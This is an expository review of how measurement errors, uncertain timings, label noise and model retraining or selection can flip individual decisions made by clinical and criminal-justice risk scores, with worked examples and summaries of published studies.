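For total cholesterol, the 10% comes from the US rules for certifying laboratories, which set it as the maximum total error, not a typical one. The same rules allow 25% for HDL cholesterol, so Gupta and colleagues assumed a smaller error for that test than the rules permit. They had no comparable standard for blood pressure. The average reading in their survey was 133 mmHg, so their range was about 13 mmHg in either direction. Errors of that size seem plausible for a single hurried reading, but the only specific blood pressure error they quantify is much smaller. Some of the studies behind the equations used a device that read 2 to 3 mmHg too low.

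Age has a different kind of error because people give their age at their last birthday. The recorded age is therefore never too high and is on average half a year too low. The studies behind the equations usually recorded age the same way, so the errors in training and in use should cancel on average. But the recorded age still jumps by a year on each birthday, so a woman just below the threshold can qualify for a statin overnight because she has turned 61. Gupta and colleagues point out that the official calculator accepts ages with decimals, which would remove the jump.

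Applying the same 10% error to every blood test would be a mistake. The two CVs given earlier for sodium combine to about 1.2%, so a 10% error is more than eight times too large. It would turn a normal sodium of 140 mmol/L into 126 or 154, and doctors would regard either as seriously abnormal. Bilirubin has a CV of about 22%, so a 10% error is less than half as large as it should be.

How much an error matters also depends on how much people differ from one another. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026) divided the variation within one person by the variation between people, using three large sets of patient records. The ratio was about 0.2 to 0.6 for the number and size of red blood cells. It was about 0.7 to 1.2 for potassium, glucose, sodium and calcium, so one person's results vary roughly as much as results differ between people. A single potassium reading is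 therefore a much noisier input for a model that has to tell patients apart than a red cell measurement is, even though the CV of potassium may look small.

American guidelines no longer use the equations that Gupta and colleagues tested. According to *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a commentary on the new guideline, a calculator called PREVENT has replaced them for adults aged 30 to 79, with category limits at 3%, 5% and 10%. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* reports that the inputs still include total and HDL cholesterol and blood pressure, but now also include an estimate of kidney function, which adds another noisy laboratory test. That study calculated the risk for many combinations of inputs, which shows how steeply the risk responds to each input but not how many people would change category.

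Nobody seems to have repeated the simulation by Gupta and colleagues for PREVENT, and it is hard to guess whether the result would be higher or lower. With three limits instead of two, more people are close to one. But under the new guideline, doctors should weigh factors such as family history and kidney disease as well as the score for people in the middle categories, so a change of category will not always change the treatment.

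### Machine-learning models

The closest machine-learning counterpart is *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a set of tests for medical models before hospitals start using them. One test changes the inputs slightly and counts the patients whose yes-or-no decision changes. *RISED* tried four changes: random noise of 5%, random noise of 10%, and multiplying everyone's age by 1.05 or by 1.06. Each new decision was compared with the one from the recorded inputs, which stand in for the true values. The decision threshold was a predicted probability of 0.50.

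The researchers first used 10,000 computer-generated patients. They trained XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on 8,000 of them and tested it on the other 2,000. The flip rate ranged from 2.5% for an age change to 10.1% for the 10% noise. It averaged 6.4% over the four changes, above the researchers' limit of 5%. The model looked excellent by the usual measure of accuracy, ranking a patient with the outcome above one without it 96% of the time.

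Only 3.6% of these patients had scores within five percentage points of the threshold. Since the 10% noise flipped the decisions for 10.1%, the scores of at least 6.5% of all patients must have moved by more than five points. One would expect such large moves from a model made of decision trees, because its scores change in jumps.

The average flip rate was much lower on real data from Diabetes 130, which covers 99,492 hospital stays of patients with diabetes. The model predicted whether a patient would return to hospital, and its average flip rate was 0.04%, or about 8 of the 19,899 stays in the test set. Taken at face value, this model is 160 times as stable as the first one.

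Bellibatlu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but other results in their paper suggest that hardly any patients in the hospital data had scores near 0.50. The model's average squared error was 0.096, about the same as if every patient had been given a probability of 11%. It also ranked patients poorly, so it probably gave few of them high scores. When the researchers moved the threshold in steps between 0.10 and 0.90, up to 49.1% of decisions changed. With so few high scores, those changes must have happened at the low end of that range, so about half of the patients must have had scores between 0.10 and 0.50.

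If this is right, the 0.04% flip rate is mostly due to the threshold. At 0.50, the model would flag almost nobody, so no hospital would choose that threshold. To be useful, the model would need a threshold somewhere near 0.10 or 0.15, where the scores are crowded together and the flip rate would probably be much higher. The simulation at 0.50 is therefore weak evidence of how stable the model would be in use.

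The other health datasets fit this explanation. Among the five for which the paper gives the share of people with the outcome, the flip rate rises with that share, as one would expect if a more common outcome brings more scores up towards 0.50:

| Data and outcome | People with the outcome | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| National interview survey 2024, heart disease | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| National interview survey 2023, diabetes | 11.2% | 1.7% |
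| National examination survey 2021–2023, diabetes | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| National telephone survey 2024, heart disease | 21.1% | 3.6% |
| Computer-generated patients | 30% | 6.4% |

Results from five datasets with different inputs are inconclusive. The average flip rate was between 0.9% and 2.1% on three datasets about credit and income. It was 7.8% on a dataset of heart patients, but that test set had only 61 people.

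The flip rate also depended on the type of model. On the computer-generated patients, it averaged 6.4% with XGBoost, 2.7% with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and 1.9% with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. All three ranked patients about equally well, so a developer who compared them only on accuracy could choose a model with about three times the flip rate of another without noticing.

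The noise is the weakest part of the study. Bellibatlu and colleagues intended it to resemble variation between laboratories, but the computer-generated patients have no laboratory tests. Their inputs include age, existing illnesses, earlier hospital visits, body mass index and neighbourhood poverty. It is hard to say what a 10% error in a count of hospital visits would mean. The age changes are also too large to be ordinary mistakes, since a factor of 1.05 makes a 70-year-old three and a half years older. The researchers call the random noise a baseline and recommend that hospitals replace it with changes that occur in their data, such as a switch of units or diagnosis codes. The 10.1% is therefore better evidence about the model than about how often decisions about real patients flip.

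### Noise taken from laboratory studies

Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, trained seven common types of model to diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood tests, using the records of 1,422 patients who came to the emergency department of a Milan hospital in early 2020. They used published coefficients of variation for analytical error and for biological variation in healthy people, and estimated the biological variation in COVID-19 patients from repeated tests of the same patients. They then added random errors of these sizes to the test data and compared the models' accuracy before and after.

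The best accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The paper doesn't report how many decisions flipped, but accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of yes-or-no decisions that flip, since each flip makes at most one correct decision wrong. The model that kept the most accuracy lost 0.25 on average, so at least 25% of its decisions must have flipped.

That is far more than in any other simulation described here, and there are two reasons to doubt that real repeat tests would have as large an effect. One is that the printed formula for the noise multiplies each test result by its CV and uses the product as the variance, when it should be the standard deviation. For a white cell count of 1.0 with a CV of 10%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 0.10. If the researchers' software followed the printed formula, the noise was too large for tests with small numerical values and too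 small for tests with large ones. The noise cannot have been extreme, however, because the overall distributions of four of the most informative tests did not detectably change.

The other reason applies even if the formula is only a misprint. The recorded results already contained one round of error, so the altered results contained two. A real second blood test would contain only one, like the first. The models should therefore be about as accurate on a second set of real tests as on the first, even if they gave many patients a different answer. The fall in accuracy shows the effect of using a model on noisier data than it was trained on, which is the mismatch described earlier.

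This also explains why the researchers could recover the lost accuracy. They gave some models 100 noisy copies of each patient's data during training, and the best accuracy on noisy data rose to 0.79, almost the same as on the original data. Part of this recovery may be artificial, because the size of the added noise depended on whether the patient had COVID-19, and a model could in principle have learned to use that.

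Flip counts have the opposite problem, because Li, Bellibatlu and their colleagues counted flips against the recorded value. By the formulas given earlier, two real tests would disagree about 1.4 times as often. Studies of actual repeat tests are harder to find than simulations, but Campagner and colleagues mention a 1997 study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which recordings taken one minute apart led to grossly different interpretations in 4 of 10 cases.

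Collecting more training data may not help much. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) trained 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer. Larger samples reduced the uncertainty due to sample size, but the uncertainty due to modelling choices and to differences in populations and how they were measured remained large.

### Time since a paracetamol overdose

Some rules use the time since an event, which people often report from memory. In paracetamol poisoning, the threshold for treatment depends on that time. *Randomised open label exploratory, safety and tolerability study with calmangafodipir* explains that British doctors plot the concentration of the drug in the blood against the hours since the overdose. Patients whose point is above a treatment line get an antidote, acetylcysteine, while those below it get none and may be able to go home.

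Lim and Cha (2025), in *Evaluation of cut-off values in acute paracetamol poisoning*, give the British line as 100 mg/L at 4 hours and 25 mg/L at 12 hours. It therefore halves every 4 hours:

treatment line = 100 × 2^(−(hours − 4)/4) mg/L

One extra hour lowers the line by 16%, and one hour less raises it by 19%. A one-hour error in the recorded time therefore has the same effect as a large laboratory error.

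Suppose a hypothetical patient says he took the tablets at 18:00, and a nurse draws blood at 02:00. After 8 hours the treatment line is at 50 mg/L. His result is 46, so he gets no antidote. If he actually took the tablets at 17:00, 9 hours have passed, the line is at 42, and he should be treated. His margin in time is 4 × log₂(50/46) = 0.48 hours, so the decision would change if he took the tablets 29 minutes earlier than he said. If errors in reported times were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one hour, he would have about a 32% chance of getting the wrong decision.

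Countries also set the line at different heights. *Impact of Amending the Acetylcysteine Marketing Authorisation on Treatment of Paracetamol Overdose* describes an older British line that started at 200 mg/L, a lower British line that started at 100 for patients at special risk, and an American line that starts at 150. Someone with 120 mg/L after 4 hours would now get the antidote in Britain but not in the United States. This difference comes from the threshold, so it does not count as a flip.

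The choice of starting time can determine whether a patient is above or below the line. Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertain timing of reported acetaminophen ingestion in an adolescent analgesic overdose*, describes a 16-year-old who took paracetamol for toothache between 20:00 one evening and 04:00 the next morning. At 15:00 his blood contained 22.3 mg/L. This is well above the American line of about 11 mg/L at 19 hours, counted from the first tablets, but well below the line of about 45 mg/L at 11 hours, counted from the last. The line is unreliable for tablets taken over several hours, and his doctors gave the antidote because the timing was uncertain. The blood result was also in doubt because his bilirubin was very high, which can falsely raise the results of some paracetamol tests.

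Doctors can protect patients by erring on the side of treatment. When accounts of the time since the overdose differed, Lim and Cha used the longest, which gives the lowest treatment line. When the time is completely unknown, *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* suggests giving the antidote to anyone strongly suspected of taking a toxic dose, so a French-style single limit is unnecessary. This avoids the dangerous kind of flip, in which a patient who needs the antidote doesn't get it, but it also exposes some people who don't need the drug to its frequent side effects.

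Some decisions would be wrong even if the time of the overdose were known exactly, and a second blood test can catch such cases. In the study by Lim and Cha, 7 of the 194 patients were below the line on their first test and above it on the second. *Delayed Acetaminophen Absorption Resulting in Acute Liver Failure* describes a woman whose doctors assumed she had taken an overdose 4 hours earlier, when she was last seen well. Her first result was well below the line, but her body absorbed the drug unusually late and her liver failed.

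Lim and Cha did not check reported times against the real ones, so the typical size of the error remains unclear. No one appears to have measured a flip rate for timing errors in paracetamol poisoning.

### Time since a stroke

Many strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and doctors can give a drug to dissolve it. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of its 2026 guideline, supports this treatment within 4.5 hours of the stroke without advanced brain imaging. Selected patients can have it between 4.5 and 9 hours, or when the time of the stroke is unknown, if advanced imaging shows they are suitable.

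Often nobody knows exactly when a stroke began. *Outcome of Stroke Patients with Unknown Onset* covers 5,909 German patients who had a clot removed mechanically. The time of onset was known for 59.2% of them. For 31.3%, the hospital knew only when someone had last seen the patient well, and for 9.5% it knew neither time.

Counting from when a patient was last known to be well can overestimate the time since a stroke but never underestimate it. If a man goes to bed healthy at 23:00 and wakes at 07:00 unable to move his arm, the recorded time is 8 hours, even if the stroke happened at 06:30. Without advanced imaging, he would miss a treatment he was still in time to receive.

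The first recorded time can also be too late, which makes the stroke look more recent than it was, so a patient may appear eligible after the 4.5 hours have passed. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services summarises a study in which the times first noted by ambulance crews and emergency staff differed, for most patients, from those that stroke specialists later established. Pulsara's *This Often Inaccurate Metric Could Mean Life or Death*, a company blog post, reports second-hand that in a study of this kind the times differed for 74% of patients, and the first one was too late for 58%.

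Suppose an ambulance crew records that a woman was last well at 13:00, and the hospital is ready to treat her at 17:00, 30 minutes within the limit. If her daughter then remembers hearing slurred speech on the phone at noon, at least 5 hours have passed, and the woman now needs advanced imaging to qualify. The same one-hour correction would make no difference to someone who arrived 40 minutes after a stroke. The 74% is therefore how often the times disagree, and the flip rate must be lower, because only corrections that cross the limit change the decision. Advanced imaging reduces the problem by using direct evidence about the brain instead of the recorded time, but only in hospitals that have it.

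### The age of a pregnancy

Doctors use gestational age, the time since a pregnancy began, to judge whether a baby could survive outside the womb and when a pregnancy is overdue. They often estimate it from ultrasound measurements of the fetus. In *Deep learning to estimate gestational age from fly-to cineloop videos*, Viswanathan, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024) compared ultrasound estimates with dates established earlier in the same pregnancies, in North Carolina and Zambia. Estimates from expert scans in the second and third trimesters were wrong by 4.8 days on average, and 88.3% were within 10 days. Estimates from a model using short ultrasound videos were wrong by 3.9 days on average.

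If the experts' errors are normally distributed, an average error of 4.8 days corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 days. A woman who is actually three days past a limit would then have a 31% chance of being dated before it. If a clinic's patients are spread evenly over the last 26 weeks (182 days) of pregnancy, an average error of 4.8 days would put about 2.6% of them on the wrong side of any one limit. Both percentages are estimated from the average error. Viswanathan and colleagues did not count changed decisions, and no measured flip rate for eligibility seems to be available.

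Less experienced staff would probably make larger errors, which the researchers simulated by adding random errors averaging 7.5% to the experts' measurements. They based this figure on published comparisons between operators. They then used their model to look for estimates that differed from the expert's by at least 10 days. It detected 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other scans.

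They chose 10 days because American guidelines replace the existing date when a scan in the middle of the second trimester differs from it by more than that. This rule creates its own jump. Suppose a woman is 20 weeks pregnant according to her last period. If the scan suggests 9 days less, she keeps her date, but if it suggests 11 days less, her doctor changes the date by the full 11 days. A two-day difference between scans, well within the experts' average error, therefore moves her by 11 days relative to every later limit in the pregnancy.

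## Experiments that retrain or replace the model

The simulations above kept the model fixed and changed a person's measurements. Other researchers keep each person's record fixed, build many versions of the model, and count the decisions that differ between versions. Their headline figures range from about 1% to about 50%, and much of that range comes from differences in what they count. A small example shows how the measures differ.

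### Five people and four models

A hypothetical lender uses model A and has three alternatives, B, C and D. The table lists the models' decisions about five applicants and whether each applicant would repay.

| Applicant | Would repay | A (in use) | B | C | D | Self-consistency | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve | 1 | 0% |
| Ben | yes | reject | reject | reject | reject | 1 | 0% |
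| Cara | no | approve | reject | reject | reject | 0.50 | 50% |
| Dan | no | reject | approve | approve | reject | 0.33 | 67% |
| Eve | yes | approve | approve | approve | reject | 0.50 | 50% |

Every model is wrong about Ben and one other person, so each has an error rate of 40%. With the tolerance written as ε, the condition for belonging to the ε-Rashomon set is

error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

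All four models meet it even when ε is zero. *Rashomon Capacity* instead defines ε as a fixed ceiling on a model's loss, not a distance from the best model, so the same value can describe very different sets of models.

Marx and colleagues introduced two measures that compare the model in use with the rest of the set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one other model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that a switch to any single other model would change. The formulas differ only in the order of the steps:

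ambiguity = average over people of (maximum over models of disagreement)

discrepancy = maximum over models of (average over people of disagreement)

Disagreement is 1 if a model's decision about a person differs from A's, and 0 otherwise. Three of the five people (Cara, Dan and Eve) could get a different decision if another model replaced A, so ambiguity is 60%. Switching from A to B changes the decisions for Cara and Dan, and no other switch changes more than two decisions, so discrepancy is 40%.

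Self-consistency does not depend on which model is in use. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, defined it as the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If K₁ of K models approve an applicant and K₀ reject, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × K₀ × K₁ / (K × (K − 1))

Dan's self-consistency is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33, and the average over all five applicants is 0.67. With many models, the lowest possible value is about 0.5, which occurs when the models split evenly on a person. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) applies the pairwise decision flip rate to medical models. This rate is one minus self-consistency, so it averages 33% here.

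All of these measures count Ben as perfectly stable, although he would repay and every model rejects him. Ambiguity also gives Eve, whom one model in four would reject, the same weight as Dan, on whom the models split evenly. It can rise but not fall as researchers add models, much like the count of possible flips in the simulations. Discrepancy does not show that switching to B and switching to D affect different people. Two of the five applicants have no chance of a flip, but the average flip rate of 33% could suggest that everyone has a one-in-three chance.

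Self-consistency also depends on how many models make each set of decisions. B and C make identical decisions. If the lender dropped C as a duplicate, average self-consistency would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, while ambiguity and discrepancy would stay the same.

Measures based on decisions do not capture how much a score changes. With a threshold of 0.50, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreement, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement. Rashomon capacity instead measures how far apart one person's scores are across the Rashomon set. For a yes-or-no outcome, it runs from 1, when all models give the same score, to 2, when the set contains one model that gives a score of 0 and another that gives a score of 1. The decision can stay the same even when the capacity is high, because the scores may all lie on one side of the threshold.

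### New training data and new random seeds

Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency on COMPAS, a widely used set of American criminal justice records for predicting reoffending. They made 101 bootstrap training samples, each as large as the original data and drawn from it at random, with repeats allowed. They trained a random forest on each sample and compared the forests' predictions for people outside the training data.

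About half of these people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 18% of the forests predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. Cooper and colleagues proposed ensembles that abstain in such cases. A standard fairness check would have revealed little of this problem, because average error rates for white and non-white people differed by only one percentage point.

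On census data for predicting income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9. The forests misclassified 17% of people, compared with 37% on COMPAS, so their predictions could differ from one another less often. Their predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

Two features of the design probably make the COMPAS figures higher than a developer would see in practice. The 101 forests did not have to be equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may come from forests that a developer would have rejected. Each bootstrap sample also leaves out about 37% of the people in the original data, a much bigger change than adding a few months of new records.

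Training a random forest is itself random, so this design mixes the effect of new data with the effect of chance during training. Miller and Blume separated the two by retraining each model 100 times, either on a new training sample each time or on the same sample with a new random seed. The seed is the number that determines a neural network's starting values and the order in which training uses the data. The models ranged from logistic regressions with 6 parameters to neural networks with about 34,000, and each version made predictions for the same 10,000 people.

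On simulated patients, all the models were 72 to 74% accurate. The table shows how much the predictions for a single patient varied, measured as the width of the range that contains 95% of them. It covers patients with a true risk of 40 to 50% and models trained on 500 cases each.

| Model | New training data | Same data, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 39 points | 11 points |
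| Network with two hidden layers | 49 points | 14 points |

In these simulations, the range of a network's predictions from changing seeds alone was little more than a quarter of the range from new training data, which corresponds to roughly 8% of the variance from new data. These figures do not support Miller and Blume's conclusion, drawn from the simulations and from data on heart attack patients, that seeds alone can move predictions about as much as new training data. Seeds may matter relatively more in larger samples, because with 5,000 training cases new data moved the networks' predictions by only 13 to 15 points.

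The gap is wider still for decisions. The threshold in the simulation was about 53%. If a network's predictions for a patient with a true risk of 45% are normally distributed around that risk, two retrained networks lead to different decisions 39% of the time when the range is 49 points, and about 2% of the time when it is 14 points. The 2% figure could be higher for some patients, since an unusual training sample can move the predictions from every seed closer to the threshold.

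The heart attack data came from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The decision threshold was also about 7%. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but much of the variation was among high-risk patients, where a change in predicted risk from 25 to 40% leaves the patient above the threshold. The smaller version of this experiment was also a hard test for a neural network. At a 7% death rate, 500 patients include only about 35 deaths, and few developers would fit a network with 34,000 parameters to so little data.

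Lockfisch and colleagues studied random starts on a larger scale, training 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image in the groups of 50 copies described earlier. The share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

The 50% is a form of ambiguity, so it overstates how often two networks disagree. If one copy out of 50 gives a different diagnosis from the rest, two copies drawn at random disagree about that image only 4% of the time. If the copies split evenly between two diagnoses, they disagree 51% of the time. An ambiguity of 50% can therefore correspond to an average flip rate anywhere from 2% to 26%.

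Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained copies should disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided the copies are well calibrated as a group. On breast ultrasound, a smaller and a larger network of the same family misclassified about 15% and 11% of images, respectively, which suggests a flip rate in roughly that range. For blood cells, the flip rate would be about 1%.

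### Agreement among models for Catalan prisons

Models that are often wrong may still mostly agree with each other, because they may be wrong about the same people. RisCanvi, a scoring tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, provides a test of this. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as level of education and age at the start of criminal activity, to rate the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Prison staff consider this rating in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

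In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 to identify who had reoffended and returned to prison within five years. They trained new models on the earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models were simple point scores with whole-number weights, required never to lower the risk for a worse value on any item. Ten searches for models with similar accuracy and small differences in error rates between groups produced 78 models.

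Two models drawn at random from this pool agreed about a person 91% of the time, which is a pairwise flip rate of 9%. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78 models, so the ambiguity was about 30%.

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest average self-consistency that a set of models can have, given its error rate. If K models have an average error rate of L, then an average of μ = K × L models are wrong about each person, and

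average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where δ is the fractional part of μ. The bound follows from counting pairs. On a yes-or-no question, a right model and a wrong one always disagree, so if r models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs disagree. The total is largest when the errors fall as evenly as possible across people, and it shrinks when the models make mistakes about the same people.

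In the lender's example, K is 4 and L is 0.4, so μ is 1.6, δ is 0.6, and the bound is 0.40. The actual average is 0.67 because the models' mistakes overlap, most of all on Ben.

With many models, the bound is close to 1 − 2L(1 − L). Point scores built without the search for smaller group differences were wrong about 35% of the people released in 2019. At that error rate, 78 models could agree as little as 54% of the time, far less than the 91% observed. The models agreed this often despite having quite different weights, and they disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold.

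The COMPAS forests had almost the same error rate as the prison models, and therefore almost the same bound, but their predictions were much less consistent. One likely reason is that all 78 prison models learned from the same data, while each COMPAS forest had its own sample. The kind of model probably matters too, and Singh and Castillo suggest that their restrictions left fewer ways for the models to differ. The 91% is good evidence that the choice among similar point scores matters little for most prisoners, but it leaves out the effect of training on a different set of releases. It also measures agreement among the new models, not between them and the tool that prisons now use.

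For the people on whom the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose a lowest-risk policy, which gives each person the lowest score from any model in the pool. If even one of the 78 models predicts that a person will not return to prison, that becomes the prediction. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Prisoners usually cannot see how a model calculates their score, so without the policy they have little chance of contesting it by pointing to an equally good model with a better result.

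| Result for people released in 2019 | Plain point scores | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False alarms among people who did not return | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed cases among people who returned | 17.0% | 31.1% |

About 290 of every 1,000 people released returned to prison. The policy would prevent about 108 false alarms but miss about 41 more people who do return. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety.

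The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the plain point scores predicted a return for about 55% of a group in which 29% returned. Almost any rule that lowers scores would have made them more accurate. The researchers compared their lowest-risk policy with combining the models, choosing one at random, and taking the highest score, but a single model with a higher threshold might do as well.

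The policy also leaves some arbitrariness, because its results depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a developer who searches longer for models will classify more people as low-risk. The policy suits only decisions in which a high score harms the person, as Singh and Castillo recognise when they recommend it for punitive decisions. If used to prescribe statins, it would withhold the drug from anyone whom even one model scored below the threshold.

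### Larger training samples

More training data should also make models agree more. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, calculated the effect from statistical theory, without retraining anything. One of their examples is a logistic regression that uses nine patient characteristics, including age and blood test results, to predict which intensive care patients will develop acute kidney injury. They assumed a "true" model with plausible weights and applied it to the records of 20,413 patients. The variance of a prediction then follows a simple rule:

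variance of a person's predicted log-odds = (a factor that depends on the person's characteristics) / (number of patients in the training sample)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. The researchers used this variance to calculate the chance that a newly trained model would put each patient on the wrong side of a 10% threshold.

| Training sample | Average width of the 95% range | Average chance of the wrong side | Highest chance for any patient |
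|---|---|---|---|
| 511 patients | 17 points | 13% | 50% |
| 20,413 patients | 2.7 points | 2.2% | 50% |

The smaller sample is the minimum that earlier guidance by the same group recommends for this model. The larger sample is 40 times as big, so its errors should be about 6.3 (√40) times smaller, and the average widths match this. The average chance of landing on the wrong side falls by nearly the same factor, as expected from the earlier formula in which flips are proportional to σ. The highest chance stays at 50%, because a patient whose true risk is exactly at the threshold is equally likely to fall on either side, however small the errors are.

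Small training samples can make a model's decisions less reliable for minorities than for other patients. When Riley and colleagues included ethnicity in the model and assumed 795 training patients, the average chance of falling on the wrong side of the decision threshold was 10% for white patients and 19% for Asian patients, who made up about 2% of the data. Without ethnicity in the model, precision was similar across the groups.

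The 2.2% is probably optimistic for a real project. The calculation assumes that the developer already knows which variables to use and how they combine, so only the weights are uncertain. Larger samples do little to reduce disagreement from other sources, as the ovarian cancer models mentioned earlier showed.

### Errors in the training data

Labels, the recorded outcomes a model learns from, can also be wrong. A hospital may have missed a diagnosis, or a court record may list a conviction under the wrong person. Retraining on the same data with new random seeds cannot reveal the effect of such errors, because every copy learns from the same wrong labels.

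Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, start from the set of all datasets that could plausibly be the correct one. A decision is robust if no dataset in the set would lead to a model that changes it. Checking every dataset separately would take far too long, but for linear models with wrong labels the researchers found an exact shortcut. In such a model, a person's score is a weighted sum of all the training labels:

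score = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Each y is a label, either +1 or −1. Each z depends on the characteristics of the person and of the people in the training data, but not on any label. A computer can therefore calculate how far changing each label would move the score towards the threshold. It changes the most influential labels first, up to the permitted number, and checks whether the score has crossed the threshold.

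| Share of labels that may be wrong | Income predictions that could change | Mortgage predictions that could change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.25% | 18.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 66.3% |

These are worst-case flips. The most damaging set of wrong labels is different for each person, so no single corrected dataset would change all 49.3% of the income predictions. Ordinary mistakes also tend to offset one another. If 100 labels are wrong and each pushes a score equally far in a random direction, the typical net effect is about 10 times that of one label, compared with 100 times in the worst case, when they all push the same way. The more useful finding may be that about half of the income predictions would stay the same no matter which 1% of the labels were wrong.

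Meyer and colleagues found that income predictions were more robust for men than for women in four of the five American states they examined, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers likely label errors instead of the worst case. Its method needs an estimate of how often labels are wrong, for example that hospital records miss 20% of true cases of a disease. From this and the frequency of the disease, it calculates the probability that each label is wrong. It then changes labels at random with those probabilities, discards any draw with an untypical number of changes, and trains a model on each corrected dataset. For each person, it reports the average chance of a mistaken prediction. The paper calls this chance "ambiguity", which is confusing because the term also means the share of people with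 conflicting predictions.

One study tested the effects of wrong labels on five clinical datasets by hiding 5, 20 or 40% of the positive cases. With 40% of deaths hidden in a mortality dataset, an ordinary logistic regression was wrong about 33.2% of patients. A standard method that allows for wrong labels reduced this to 19.4%. But with either method, a developer would have misjudged whether the prediction was correct for 19.5% of patients. This share matches the share of wrong labels whichever model the developer chooses, so it is not a flip rate. A method can therefore compensate for wrong labels on average without letting anyone tell which patients it got wrong.

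The models trained on corrected datasets can help find doubtful records. In data on patients with shock, where 40% of positive cases were hidden, Nagaraj and colleagues removed the 20% of training records with the highest chance of a mistake. The error was 14.9% lower than with a standard way of choosing which records to remove. The benefit depends on knowing roughly how often the labels are wrong.

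### Updating a model

When a developer retrains a model on similar data, the pairwise flip rate is the expected share of people whose decisions will change, and discrepancy is the largest share that could change. Most updates are meant to improve the model, so some of the changes will be corrections and the rest will be arbitrary.

An update can make a model more stable overall but less stable for particular people. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a smaller network with a larger one on breast ultrasound, and average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%. The share of images on which all 50 copies of the model agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points, but 30.8% of images switched between agreement and disagreement. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of images gained a unanimous diagnosis and 9% lost one.

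Replacing RisCanvi would change many more predictions. In the tests by Singh and Castillo, RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who returned to prison. It predicted a return for about 8% of those released in 2019, compared with about 55% for the new point scores, so at least 46% of predictions would change. Most of these changes would occur because the new scores predict a return more often, which is closer to a change of threshold than to a flip between equally good models.

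However, the current tool has higher plain accuracy, at 71.5% compared with 64.6%. This is a poor reason to keep it, since predicting that nobody will return would be right 71% of the time. But this gap shows that whether an old and a new model count as equally accurate can depend entirely on the measure.

Singh and Castillo also note that a prisoner's progress may not show in their score if the model is updated between assessments. For example, a prisoner might improve their education, which lowers the score, and then be assessed with an updated model that gives education less weight or leaves it out. Singh and Castillo did not have the data to measure how often this happens.

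### Choosing between published scores

Studies that compare published risk scores often report far more disagreement than retraining experiments do. *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention* (Navickas, Glaveckaitė and colleagues, 2026) applied nine cardiovascular scores to 11,174 Lithuanian adults with metabolic syndrome, a combination of risk factors such as high blood pressure, a large waist and raised blood sugar. At each score's own threshold for statins, 67.4% of the adults were eligible under the European SCORE2 and 3.0% under the Australian AusCVDRisk. Overall, 73.5% were eligible under at least one score, but only 1.9% under all nine.

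Almost 72% of these people would therefore get conflicting decisions, but the nine scores are not a Rashomon set. AusCVDRisk predicts disease over five years and SCORE2 over ten. Another score predicts only heart attacks and coronary deaths. The thresholds differ, and the researchers used a version of SCORE2 adjusted for countries with very high risk, which include Lithuania. They also did not follow the patients to see which score was most accurate. Even if SCORE2 and AusCVDRisk ranked everyone in the same order, they would disagree about 64% of people because one selects so many more than the other.

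It is fairer to compare scores that select similar numbers of people. QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, made 39.0% of people eligible, and the American Pooled Cohort Equations made 38.0% eligible. Based on the overlap that Navickas and colleagues report, the two scores classify roughly 16% of people differently. Only about one percentage point of this is due to the difference in numbers, and the rest comes from selecting different people. Some of that remaining difference may be justified, because the two scores come from different populations and define cardiovascular disease slightly differently.

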